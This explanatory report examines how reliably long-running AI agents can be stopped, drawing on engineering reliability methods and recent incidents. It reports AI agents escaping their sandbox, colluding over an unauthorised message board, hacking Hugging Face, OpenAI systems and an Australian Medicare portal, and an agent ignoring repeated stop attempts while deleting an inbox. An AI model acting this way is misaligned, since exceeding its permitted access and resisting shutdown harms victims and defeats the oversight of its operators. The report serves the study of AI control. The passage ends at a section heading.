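# How reliable are kill switches and suspension for long-running autonomous AI systems?

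## What it means to stop an AI system

A kill switch is a control that stops a machine quickly in an emergency, when there is no time for the ordinary shutdown. Escalators, petrol stations and racing cars have one, and nuclear reactors have an elaborate version. The term is newer and less precise when applied to AI systems. *AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), a briefing from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, uses it for mechanisms that let an organisation rapidly shut down processes it believes to be contributing to a harmful event in progress. *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from a conference of more than 100 participants, refers to an "off switch" and calls for the shutdown to be effective. Neither wording specifies exactly what must be shut down. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill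 AI?* (Frazier, 2026) includes this among the points that remain "dangerously unclear" as lawmakers call for kill switches.

Questions about stopping AI systems arise mostly with agents. An AI model by itself turns inputs into outputs, such as a question into an answer. An agent is a model joined to software that lets it use tools and carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human oversight. Some agents run for minutes, while others can work for days or months, and designers of remote or unattended systems plan for years of operation. To halt an agent, someone has to notice the need in time and decide to act. The command then has to arrive, the hardware has to carry it out, and the halt has to cover every copy of the system without the system interfering. Even then, the stop has failed if the halted system, or whatever it was controlling, continues to do harm.

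### The parts of a deployed agent

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to pay its invoices. The agent has access to a mailbox, the accounts ledger and the bank's payment interface. Every day it reads the new invoices, checks them against orders and schedules payments. After three months it starts paying a supplier that does not exist, and the finance director wants it stopped.

A person trying to stop an AI agent has to deal with several things. The model weights are the learned numbers that make up the model, stored in a large file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run. The inference servers are the computers that run the model, and they usually belong to the developer or a cloud company and serve many other customers. The harness is the software that connects the model to files, accounts and tools and carries out the actions it calls for. The agent also has a stored memory of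 logs, notes and summaries, and it has credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give it access to services such as a bank or mailbox. The person also has to deal with the effects the agent has already had on the world.

Developers have worked to make these parts survive one another's failure. The AI company Anthropic at first ran its hosted agents with everything inside one container, a walled-off software environment on a server. Its paper *The evolution of agentic surfaces* notes that when the container failed, the run ended too. *Scaling Managed Agents*, also from Anthropic, describes a new design that separates the harness from the sandbox, where the agent's code runs, and keeps the session log, a running record of events, outside both. If a sandbox fails, the harness reports the loss to the model as a failed tool call, and the model can retry in a new sandbox. If the harness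 crashes, a new one fetches the log and resumes from the last event. The sandbox cannot access the credentials, many of which are kept in a separate vault.

These improvements help customers, but they can hinder someone trying to stop an agent quickly, because the surrounding software may treat a killed process as a crash to recover from. Ending the whole session through the proper controls should avoid this, but killing a single component may not.

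| What the company halts | What remains |
|---|---|
| The sandbox | The harness, the model and the log. A new sandbox starts and the payments go on. |
| The harness | The log and the credentials. If automatic restart is still on, a new harness picks up at the last invoice. |
| The inference servers | Everything except the model's outputs. The agent stands still until its requests go to other servers. Every other customer of the halted servers stops too. |
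| One copy of the weights | All the other copies, any of which can run the same agent. |
| The stored memory | A working agent with no record of what it has paid. It may pay some invoices twice, and investigators lose their evidence. |
| The credentials | A running agent that can no longer reach the bank. |
| All of these | Payments the bank has already accepted, emails already sent, and any job the agent passed to someone else's software. |

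In this case, revoking the agent's credentials is probably the best first step, because it stops the harm directly and affects little else. In TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an executive of the software company ThoughtSpot makes the general case. Large organisations run thousands of connected models, agents and outside services, so a general shutdown would halt the business along with the fault, while revoking one system's access leaves the rest alone. The argument is sound, but it comes from a vendor and depends on somebody knowing which credentials the agent holds. The executive also argues that no emergency shutdown power would have prevented two of the recent incidents, but this carries less weight because a stop is meant to limit harm that prevention has missed.

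The bottom row of the table is the most difficult case. *Stopping Superintelligence*, an undated personal essay, treats it as a problem of identity, because people have to specify what counts as "off" before they can switch an agent off, and the agent may have built other machines or subcontracted its work. For example, if an invoice agent asked a supplier's agent last week to chase a refund, the supplier's agent will continue even if the invoice agent is switched off.

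### Kinds of stop

Stopping an AI system can mean throttling, suspending, shutting down or deleting it. Throttling slows an agent or narrows what it can do while it keeps running, for example by limiting it to ten payments a day instead of a thousand, or by blocking payments above a set sum. Suspension halts the agent but keeps everything it needs to resume later, usually by saving a copy of its state, called a checkpoint. Shutdown ends the run. The model's weights normally survive, so the developer can start a new agent from the same model within the hour, but the old run's memory and unfinished work may be lost. Deletion destroys the memory, the weights or both, though deleting the weights achieves little unless every copy is deleted.

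Two more specific terms overlap with these. A hardware kill switch halts an AI system by removing power, network access or working chips, without relying on the system's own software. A stasis-only shutdown halts a system but keeps it intact for restart, and gives the operator no option to destroy it. A single act can be both, because the first term describes how the system is stopped and the second describes what must survive. For example, if a technician cuts the power to the invoice agent's servers, the contents of their working memory are lost, but the weights on disk and a log held elsewhere survive. The company can then restart the agent from a point slightly before the cut.

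Who can carry out a stop depends on where in the system it acts. Feldgoise and colleagues describe levels of intervention from hardware up through software and communications, and note that the party with technical control at a given level need not be the technology's developer or owner. The company can cancel the invoice agent's bank credentials, but only the data centre's operator can disconnect the chips. Interventions at each level also vary in breadth. An operator can disconnect one chip or a whole data centre, and a network can block one address or many. Broader interventions tend to cause more collateral damage, but they may be the only option if an agent has escaped its contained environment without the deployer's knowledge.

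Machine builders already have a vocabulary for some of this. The international standard IEC 60204-1, on the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop:

- Category 0 removes power from the actuators, the motors and drives that move the machine, at once. Schneider Electric describes this as an uncontrolled stop.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine comes to rest in a controlled way, and removes it once the machine has stopped.
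- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on afterwards. The robot maker's manual page, Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, adds that the arm keeps to its trajectory as it stops.

According to wenglor's *Stop Category*, a reference page from a maker of industrial sensors, a shutdown in the event of danger may use category 0 or 1 but never category 2, which is for changes of operating mode. In ABB's *Safety manual for robot*, the emergency-stop inputs also offer only categories 0 and 1. Category 2 is presumably excluded because it leaves the drives live, so a fault or stray command could make the machine move again.

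A hardware kill switch that cuts the power without warning corresponds to category 0. An orderly shutdown, in which the invoice agent completes or cancels its current payment and writes its log before the servers turn off, is close to category 1. Suspension resembles category 1 if the operator saves the agent's state and then cuts its power and access. It resembles category 2 if the operator only pauses the agent, leaving the process in memory and the bank credentials valid. Factory standards do not accept a category 2 stop as an emergency stop.

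The comparison is limited because the standard refers to power to the actuators, the parts that push and cut, while an AI agent's nearest equivalents are its credentials and network connections, not its chips. A model that keeps computing after its network connection is closed does less harm than a server that has been shut down but whose scheduled payments still go out.

### Stopping on command and stopping on silence

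An ordinary emergency stop halts a machine when someone presses a button and the signal reaches the machine. If nobody is there to press the button, or the signal never arrives, the machine keeps running.

A dead man's switch stops a system when an expected signal fails to arrive. A train driver holds down a handle or pedal, and letting go applies the brakes. In the United States, every walk-behind lawn mower sold since 1982 has had to stop its blades within three seconds of the user releasing the controls. Emergency-stop buttons use the same principle. The button sits in a circuit that carries current while the machine runs normally, so a broken wire stops the machine just as pressing the button would.

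For an AI agent, the signal could be a permission that expires. The invoice agent's bank credential might last an hour, after which a person or a monitoring program has to renew it. If it isn't renewed, perhaps because the office has flooded or everyone has left for a long weekend without arranging cover, the payments stop. This avoids one weakness of a stop command, which needs a working connection to the system in an emergency.

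If an agent must stop whenever its permission to run isn't renewed, a fault in the renewal service will halt a healthy agent, and the longer the agent runs, the more of these false stops it will suffer. Engineers call them spurious trips, and operators who tire of them look for ways to bypass the device. Boaters are supposed to wear a cord that cuts the engine if they fall overboard, but some tie it to the boat for convenience, and people have died as a result. The signal to keep running can also continue when nobody is in charge. In 2003, a train driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, died of a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his body held the deadman pedal down. Vigilance devices address this by requiring the driver to release the pedal and press it again at intervals. A renewal script that approves every request without checking it would create the same problem for an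 AI system, and giving the agent access to the renewal key would be even worse.

### Why a long run is harder to stop

An agent that finishes in ten minutes has little need for a kill switch unless it can do serious damage in that time. Three things change when an agent runs for months.

The agent accumulates state. Long tasks often exceed the amount of text a model can take in at once, so harnesses replace older material with summaries or have the model write notes to files. As Anthropic explains, the standard techniques involve irreversible decisions about what to keep. After a year, the invoice agent's information about a supplier's new bank details or a disputed bill is spread across summaries, files and a very long log. A fresh agent from the same weights would have none of it, so a stop that loses this memory does more harm in the twelfth month than in the first.

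Other systems and people also come to depend on a long-running AI system. When one takes over paying invoices, for example, the clerks who used to pay them move to other work, and suppliers plan around the Friday payment run. McEachran (2026), in *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, warns that a kill switch could disrupt day-to-day operations around the world and that organisations need a plan for a shutdown. The Indian Express (2026) raises the same worry about power grids and financial systems, where disruption from an abrupt halt can spread. Song and colleagues give driving as an example of a critical task that another system must take over after a shutdown. This dependence makes the operator hesitate to use the switch but does not change how the switch works.

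A driver notices worn brakes on the next trip, but an emergency stop goes unused between emergencies, so it can fail without anyone noticing until it is needed. A relay sticks, a password expires, or the only engineer who knew the procedure leaves. With AI agents, the software the switch depends on also changes. In a harmless example, Anthropic's engineers added context resets to their agent harness because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. When they moved to Claude Opus 4.5, the resets were no longer needed. Stop procedures rest on similar assumptions, and the assumption that killing the container ends the run stopped being true when Anthropic replaced its first design.

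### Turing and Wiener

The idea of switching off an intelligent machine is about as old as the electronic computer. In a BBC radio talk of May 1951, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, the mathematician Alan Turing supposed that machines might come to think more intelligently than people. Even if people could keep them subservient, he said, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", the human species would feel greatly humbled. Turing mentioned the power supply in passing to make a point about human pride, not to propose a safeguard, and IEEE Spectrum's *Mocking AI Panic* treats the remark as a joke with some common sense in it. He did not discuss whether the power could be cut in time.

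In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, the mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) attacked the belief that people can intervene at any moment in a machine they have made. To avert a disaster, he argued, an operator needs both a control that would change the machine's course and the knowledge that it is time to use it. He compared an operator without that knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, who cannot stand because the muscles work but send back no signals about where the limbs are. When a machine acts on incoming data faster than people can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

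Wiener also imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory runs slowly enough for a person to stop it, and the off switch works throughout, but the owner has no reason to use it until the damage is done. His situation is closer to that of a company with an invoice agent than to stories about runaway machines.

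The question became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that during an internal test, an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after the disclosure. By November, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, an expert panel in California was recommending that state officials have the power to order an emergency shutdown.

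## How the reliability of an emergency stop is measured and tested

Engineers rate an emergency stop by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when someone needs it, because a stop can fail unnoticed between emergencies. Abrahamsen (2010) also interprets PFD as the average fraction of time that the device is broken. If a stop button is broken without anyone noticing for an average of 3.65 days a year, and emergencies are equally likely on any day, its PFD is 0.01.

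IEC 61508, the international standard for safety systems built from electrical and electronic parts, sorts such devices into four safety integrity levels.

| Safety integrity level | Probability of failure on demand | Roughly one failure in |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 demands |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 demands |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 demands |
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 demands |

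These bands apply to devices in "low demand", meaning that people need them no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as they test them. A fire detector is a typical example. For devices in frequent use, such as railway interlocking, Tveit (2015) points out that testing them more often than they are needed makes no sense, and that designers have to provide protection in other ways, such as redundancy. An AI agent's stop is in frequent use if operators halt the agent every week. Each weekly halt also shows that the stop works, as long as the operators use the emergency route and not the ordinary "pause" button.

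An integrity level means little unless the device's function is specified. Rausand's *System Reliability Theory* separates the requirement that defines the function from the requirement that sets the probability of the device performing it. A switch could meet level 3 for cutting the power to one server and still not stop the invoice agent's payments, because the bank has already scheduled them.

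### Hidden failures and proof tests

Suppose that a relay in the stop circuit fails at a constant rate λ, and that nobody can see the failure until they test the relay or need it. The probability that it has failed by time t is 1 − e^(−λt), which is very close to λt while λt is small. A proof test is a periodic trial that reveals such a fault. If the relay passes, or a technician repairs it at once, the probability drops back to zero and starts to climb again. With a time T between tests, it rises in a nearly straight line from zero to λT, and the average height of that line is half its final height:

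PFD ≈ λT/2

The UK Health and Safety Executive's *Partial Proof Testing Example* uses the same formula for low-demand devices whose repair time is short compared with the interval between tests.

If a relay has λ = 0.02 a year, or one hidden failure in every 50 years of service, yearly tests give a PFD of 0.02 × 1 / 2 = 0.01, on the border between levels 1 and 2. With monthly tests, the same relay has a PFD of about 0.0008. If nobody tests it, the probability that it has failed by year 15 is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 0.26. Because the PFD is proportional to λ times T, testing twice as often lowers it as much as buying a relay that fails half as often, and is usually cheaper.

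Fully testing the emergency stop on a long-running AI system requires stopping the system. An operator whose suppliers are waiting for Friday's payments will want to postpone the test, and testing every three years instead of every year triples the probability of failure on demand (PFD).

Operators can avoid the interruption by testing only part of the stop. They might press the button and check that a lamp comes on, without letting the circuit cut the power. This finds a broken button but misses a power switch that has welded shut. Suppose a yearly test of this kind reveals 80% of the hidden faults, and the other 20% stay hidden for 15 years. The detectable faults contribute 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.008 to the average PFD. The rest contribute about 0.03, so the total is nearly 0.04, roughly four times the 0.01 for a complete yearly test. Even a complete test misses some faults, because the test conditions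 differ from the emergency. SINTEF's *PDS Method Handbook* (2010), a guide from a Norwegian research institute, has a measure for these "test independent failures" that is separate from the PFD.

### Two channels with a shared fault

One way to improve a stop is to add a second channel that can halt the machine on its own. If the two channels failed independently, the probability that both were broken at time t would be about (λt)², and its average over the test interval T would be (λT)²/3. With λ = 0.02 per year and yearly tests, that average is 0.00013, about 75 times lower than for a single channel.

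Real channels are seldom that independent. The same technician may have greased both with the wrong lubricant, or both may run the same faulty update. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards at once, and a simple way to model it is to assume that a fixed share of each channel's failures hits the other channel too. If that share is 10%, each channel has a rate of 0.018 for its own faults, and the pair has a rate of 0.002 for shared ones:

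- Both channels fail separately: 0.018² / 3 ≈ 0.0001
- One shared fault disables both: 0.002 / 2 = 0.001

The total PFD is about 0.0011, and the shared fault accounts for nine tenths of it. A third identical channel would lower the total only to about 0.0010. Halving the shared portion, by using channels of different design or having different people maintain them, would lower it to about 0.0006. The second channel also makes spurious trips more likely, since either channel can now stop the machine by mistake. To reduce spurious trips, designers can install three channels and require two to agree, which on these figures gives a PFD of about 0.0013.

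A shared fault of this kind disabled the automatic stop at the Salem nuclear power station in New Jersey in February 1983. Salem's reactor had two trip breakers in series. Opening either one cut the power that held up the control rods, which then dropped into the core. Each breaker had an undervoltage coil, which opened it when the coil's current stopped, and a shunt coil, which opened it when current started. The automatic protection system acted only on the undervoltage coils, while the operators' manual trip acted on both kinds of coil.

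*LER No. 272/83-011 and -012*, an analysis by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, describes two failures of a reactor's trip breakers. On 22 February, during start-up at 20% power, the water level in the steam generators fell and the protection system sent a valid trip signal, but both breakers stayed closed. Operators tripped the reactor by hand about three seconds later, and the investigators missed the breaker failure because they concentrated on the manual trip. On 25 February, at 12% power, both breakers again failed to open on a valid signal, and the operators took 25 seconds to trip the reactor. On both days, the latches in both breakers' undervoltage attachments had been binding.

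The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. It was the first US commercial nuclear plant to fail to shut down automatically on a valid signal, according to *Anticipated transient without scram events at Salem*, a summary from the NRC's office for operating data.

A breaker of this type had already failed a routine test at the H. B. Robinson plant in December 1973, and in February 1974 the manufacturer, Westinghouse, recommended cleaning, light lubrication and inspection, initially every six months. NRC's *Bulletin 83-01* (1983), which reprints that advice, lists further failures at Connecticut Yankee, Prairie Island, St. Lucie and Salem. In every earlier case only one breaker of the pair had stuck, so the other would still have stopped the reactor. After a breaker failed at Salem's second reactor on 6 January 1983, staff serviced the first reactor's breakers, but the NRC found that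 the work orders classed the job as not safety related and required no quality review.

Undervoltage coils follow the same fail-safe principle as an emergency-stop circuit. This protects against a loss of power but not against a sticky latch. At Salem, the shunt trip opened the breakers, although it is less fail-safe because it needs current to work. The NRC ordered plants with these breakers to test the undervoltage trip separately from the shunt trip, generally within 24 hours. A test that uses both trips at once succeeds if either works, so it can hide a failure in the other, much as the quick manual trip on 22 February had done. Salem later connected the automatic signal to the shunt coils as well.

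Some of the NRC's advisers doubted that more equipment was the answer. According to the minutes of an NRC advisory meeting, W. Kerr noted that the agency's task force had blamed poor maintenance and poor management, yet proposed a second, different trip system as a principal fix. He asked how that fix addressed those causes. His objection is fair, because a different mechanism helps when a latch sticks, but the same crew can neglect the maintenance of both systems.

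The NRC's figures for the Salem analysis account for this dependence. Its analysts normally put the chance that the first breaker fails at 0.0015. If it does fail, they put the chance that the second also fails at 0.19. The chance that both fail is the product of these, 0.00028. If the breakers failed independently, it would be more than a hundred times smaller.

### The stop as a chain

Most of this arithmetic is about hardware. For an AI system, the hardware's part comes late in a sequence in which every step has to succeed, and the probability of a successful stop is a product:

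P(stop) = P(someone detects the need) × P(someone decides to stop, given detection) × P(the signal arrives, given a decision) × P(the hardware acts, given the signal) × P(the stop covers every copy, given that the hardware acts)

At a hypothetical company, monitoring catches 80% of the situations that call for an emergency stop, and managers order the stop in time in 90% of those. The signal then has a 99% chance of arriving, the hardware has a 99.9% chance of responding, and the halt has a 90% chance of covering all the running copies. Multiplying these probabilities gives 64%, so the system isn't fully stopped in about 36% of the situations that call for it, even though the switch itself works 99.9% of the time.

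| Link | Probability | Result if this link alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Decision | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| Signal | 0.99 | 0.65 |
| Hardware | 0.999 | 0.64 |
| Coverage of copies | 0.9 | 0.71 |

Perfect hardware would raise the product only from 0.6409 to 0.6415, so the company would gain far more by spending its money on monitoring. The formula is also optimistic because it leaves out the chance that the AI system interferes with the stop and the chance that harm continues after the halt. Each would multiply the product by another factor below one.

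The word "given" in the formula means that each probability must hold in an emergency where the earlier steps have succeeded. A command that normally arrives 99 times in 100 may arrive much less often while an attacker is flooding the network, and in that case 0.99 is the wrong number to use. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses rocket launches, applies this principle in its draft *Agency Advisory Circular* (2025) on systems that destroy a rocket when it strays off course. If such a system cannot survive the conditions in which it may have to act, the applicant must count its reliability as zero.

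The reliability of detection and decision is harder to measure than that of a relay, but an organisation can at least time both steps. The SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, suggests asking whether anyone would be paged within the hour on a Saturday. It also asks how long a firm would need to replace every credential, human and non-human, and when it last did so "for real rather than on paper". A firm that cannot answer these questions has no basis for entering 0.9, or any other figure, in the decision row.

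At Salem, the operators' decision to shut the reactor down by hand made up for the failed breakers on both February days. The NRC's analysts assume by default that operators fail to do this in one case out of ten. The Salem staff were trained and already at the controls during a start-up. Few companies that run an agent for months have anyone watching it that closely.

### The cost of proving a number

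Claiming a reliability of 0.999 is easy. To demonstrate it by trials alone, a tester needs a long run without failures. If the true reliability is R, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. The usual standard, 95% confidence, requires enough trials that a device with a reliability of only 0.999 would get through them all at most 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,994.2

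The tester therefore needs 2,995 trials without a failure. At one trial a day, that takes more than eight years, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 4,740 trials. Demonstrating a lower reliability of 0.99 takes only 299 trials without a failure, and 0.9 takes 29.

US federal regulations for rockets require a "highly reliable" flight safety system to have a design reliability of 0.999 at 95% confidence (eCFR). The requirement applies separately to the part on board the vehicle and to any part on the ground. If a destruct command has to pass through both, and each only just meets the standard, their combined reliability is about 0.998.

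The reliability figure for a rocket's flight termination system rests largely on an engineering argument that draws on tests of the parts, rather than on destroying 2,995 rockets. An earlier version of the rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), called the figure a "predicted" reliability and required applicants to demonstrate it by analysis, using a statistically valid model of the system. The FAA's 2025 draft covers a lower tier, which requires a reliability of 0.9 at 95% confidence. Under the draft, the agency treats this requirement as met if the applicant follows its design rules, tests the components thoroughly and carries out pre-flight checks of the whole system. The engineering argument is reasonable, but it depends on whether the engineers have thought of the ways in which the whole system can fail.

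Two other features of the rocket rules would suit AI systems. First, the required reliability depends on the damage a failure could do. The higher tier applies where a reasonably foreseeable failure would be expected to cause more than 0.01 casualties among the public, and the lower tier where the figure is between 0.001 and 0.01. Below that, the rules do not require a flight safety system. By the same reasoning, an invoice agent with a small daily payment limit needs a less reliable stop than an agent that runs a chemical plant. Second, under the FAA's draft, a reliable system must destroy the rocket when required and must not destroy a healthy one. A kill switch that stops an AI system too often by mistake fails the second requirement, and if operators disconnect it as a result, it fails the first as well.

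A simple count of successes and failures could miss an emergency stop that works late, as happened on the first flight of SpaceX's full Starship rocket on 20 April 2023. The rocket left its expected path and the automatic flight safety system issued a destruct command, but Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay", the FAA (2023) wrote in a letter to the company. Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, put the delay at about 40 seconds, and Foust's *Starship after the dust settles* reports his explanation that the rocket needed more detonation cord to break up its tanks, particularly at high altitude. Musk called the delay "way too long" and said the FAA would have to requalify the system, according to the local news site MyRGV (2023). The FAA (2023) closed its investigation that September with a list of 63 corrective actions, which included further analysis and testing of the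 flight safety system.

The FAA's 2025 draft defines a failure as the inability to perform a required function "within specified limits", so a stop that comes too late is a failure. A checklist that recorded only whether each step happened would count this case as a success, because the command went out and the rocket eventually broke up. Anyone who gives a PFD for an AI kill switch should therefore give a time limit with it. A stop that takes ten minutes may be adequate for an agent that pays invoices once a day but worthless for one that sends a thousand payments a minute.

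### Stand-down drills

The stand-down drill is the closest equivalent to a proof test for AI agents. Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* describes it as telling an agent to stand down, then checking that it has lost access to all systems and stopped all activity. The article argues that organisations should not give agents access to their systems until they have confirmed that the agents can be shut down this way, especially in national security and critical infrastructure.

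The two checks catch different faults. An idle agent that still holds a valid bank credential can resume paying at any moment, while an agent without credentials may still be running and retrying, or asking another program to do the work. For the invoice agent, the company could order the stop in the middle of a payment run, try each of the agent's credentials, and look for processes that are still alive. It should also check again after the next scheduled run, in case an automatic restart brings the agent back. Salem suggests that the company also needs a separate drill for each way of stopping the agent. If it sends a stop message, revokes the credentials and cuts the power in the same minute, it learns only that at least one of the three worked.

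Homeland Security Newswire says organisations must run the drill while agents are working together, and its main evidence is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face. The article cites findings from METR, an independent testing organisation, that about 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work separately exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says these were research systems with reduced safeguards, so the case is weak evidence of how an ordinary office agent would behave. It is stronger evidence for testing agents together, since trials of one agent at a time would not have revealed what hundreds could do as a group. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cybersecurity agency, also warned in July of cascading failures across interconnected systems.

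A drill for a team of agents has to cover cases that never arise with a single agent. When one agent stops, another may pick up its unfinished task, report its silence as a fault, or start a replacement, all of which are normal in software designed to survive crashes. The organisation therefore needs to stop one agent and watch the rest, then stop the whole team at once. In the chain formula, the single-agent drill mainly tests the signal and hardware links, while the team drill also tests coverage.

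A single successful drill is weak evidence that an emergency stop is reliable. After one success, a company can say with 95% confidence only that the reliability is above 0.05. If it drills every month without a failure, it needs almost two and a half years to support a claim of 0.9 at the same confidence. Drills are still useful because many faults in a stop procedure are major, such as an expired password or a credential that nobody knew about, and the first drill will often find them. But a buyer who wants to be "sure" that an agent will stop, as the article recommends, also needs reasons to trust the design.

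### Software and agents that adapt

The formula λT/2 assumes that a part works until it breaks at some random moment. Relays and breakers behave roughly like that, but software does not wear out. A bug in a stop program is there from the day it is written, and it causes a failure every time the conditions that trigger it occur. Repeating the same test therefore reveals almost nothing new, because a stop that works once on a given input in a given state will very probably work the next 2,994 times too. To learn how reliable the stop is, testers have to vary the conditions as real emergencies would, but they seldom know how real emergencies vary. Two copies of the same program also make poor redundant channels, because they share nearly all their bugs.

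The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) asks launch companies to identify the computing that affects safety, grade each part by how critical it is, and apply safety requirements and a development process that match the grade. It does not ask for a failure rate. The FAA's 2025 draft on flight termination, which contains the 0.9 figure, excludes the software in the termination unit. A company that advertises a single reliability figure for an AI kill switch made of relays, network software and cloud controls is therefore claiming more than the FAA asks of launch companies.

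Updates change the software that a stop depends on, so drills on an old version are weaker evidence about the new one. An update that changes the stop route or the agent's permissions ends the proof-test interval T, and the operator should test the switch again before relying on it.

The agent itself is the hardest part to describe with a failure rate. *Agent Security RFI*, a submission from the Center for a New American Security, explains that ordinary software carries out predefined instructions, while agents interpret their inputs and select their own actions. A typed order to stop is one of those inputs, and whether the agent obeys may depend on how the order is worded, what else the agent has read that day and how far it has got with its task. It may also respond differently in a drill than in a real emergency. Because such failures are not random like a relay's, a failure rate estimated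 from past drills could be badly wrong the first time circumstances change.

This is a strong reason to build at least one stop route that does not depend on how the agent interprets an instruction. A power relay or a credential server outside the agent's reach can have a well-defined failure rate, which operators can reduce through testing. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank, recounts that Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, saw an agent deleting her entire email inbox. By her account, the agent carried on despite many attempts to stop it, and she had to run to her desktop computer to shut it down.

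## Detecting the need for a stop and deciding in time

Summer Yue could run to her computer because she was looking at her inbox while the agent deleted it. People seldom watch an agent that closely when it works for months. Its operators usually depend on an alert, and before anyone decides whether to stop the agent, staff must determine whether the alert is real and how serious it is, which security teams call triage.

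Suppose the invoice agent makes its first payment to its invented supplier. No one complains, because the supplier does not exist. The monthly reconciliation turns up the payment three weeks later, an accountant spends an afternoon confirming the problem, the finance director decides within the hour to stop the agent, and the bank cancels its credential in a minute. A faster off switch would shorten only the last step, which already takes just a minute.

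### The Hugging Face timeline

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn known software weaknesses into working attacks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Most public information about what people did during the incident comes from OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, so the right-hand column below relies largely on the company's own account. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) mainly covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July and leaves out how OpenAI investigated and responded.

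| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet against the rules, having already begun to leave one another messages | An internal team at OpenAI noticed both at around this time |
| 26–27 June | Took administrator control of an internal software server | A security tool raised an alert on 27 June. On-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run did not have to stop |
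| 4–5 July | Overloaded the server until it failed | OpenAI found the intrusion, took the server offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July |
| 11 July | Extracted the first secrets from Hugging Face at 04:38 and ran the first commands there at 16:07 | OpenAI's report records no response |
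| 12–13 July | Gained administrator-level access and copied private code and data | OpenAI's report records no response |
| 16–17 July | Continued to probe OpenAI's own network | Hugging Face announced the break-in, and OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's systems | An alert came at 12:03, and staff began stopping the runs at 17:37 |
| 20 July | | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, told Hugging Face and blocked new ExploitGym runs |
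| 23–29 July | | OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using the main model's family, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July |

OpenAI began to stop the runs six days after the attack on Hugging Face ended. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but its investigators do not know why so many ended then. Hugging Face also said that it had "detected and responded to" the intrusion that week, in a statement quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation*. A company that sets its agents to run for months cannot rely on the runs ending on their own before somebody notices an attack.

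The alerts came early enough for a stop. The internal team saw the forbidden activity more than six weeks before the first secrets leaked from Hugging Face, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the leak. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to see the signs and to act on them. The June alert was a failure to act, because people investigated it and correctly traced it to agents using the server as a message board, but then let the run continue.

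Their decision is easier to criticise in hindsight. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so an alert about hacking during a run can look like a sign that the test is working. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage of 5 July did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. They repaired the server and restarted the evaluations two days later. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some of the early signals should have led to an earlier response.

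Even on 19 July, when staff did decide to stop the runs, five and a half hours passed between the alert and the first action. In that time the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. They also took full control of a host machine and created a new administrator account. At 17:34, three minutes before the responders began to stop the runs, an agent completed its ExploitGym hacking task.

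### The Medicare portal

The agents at Hugging Face crashed a server and tripped alarms, and their victim noticed them. A quieter case began on 19 June 2026, Australian time, when another internal OpenAI agent, assigned to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the aftermath from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government presented to parliament.

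OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, nearly eight weeks later. It found the break-in through a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The research task had presumably finished long before then, so a stop order would have had nothing to halt. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal another four weeks later, at 2.42 am on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff opened the message almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of the inbox. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the break-in nine days after the email.

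OpenAI said that it found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said that an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach. Neither the company that ran the agent nor the agency it broke into noticed the breach at the time. A review after the fact comes too late to stop the run that caused the harm, but it can show which other agents behave this way so that they can be halted.

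### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

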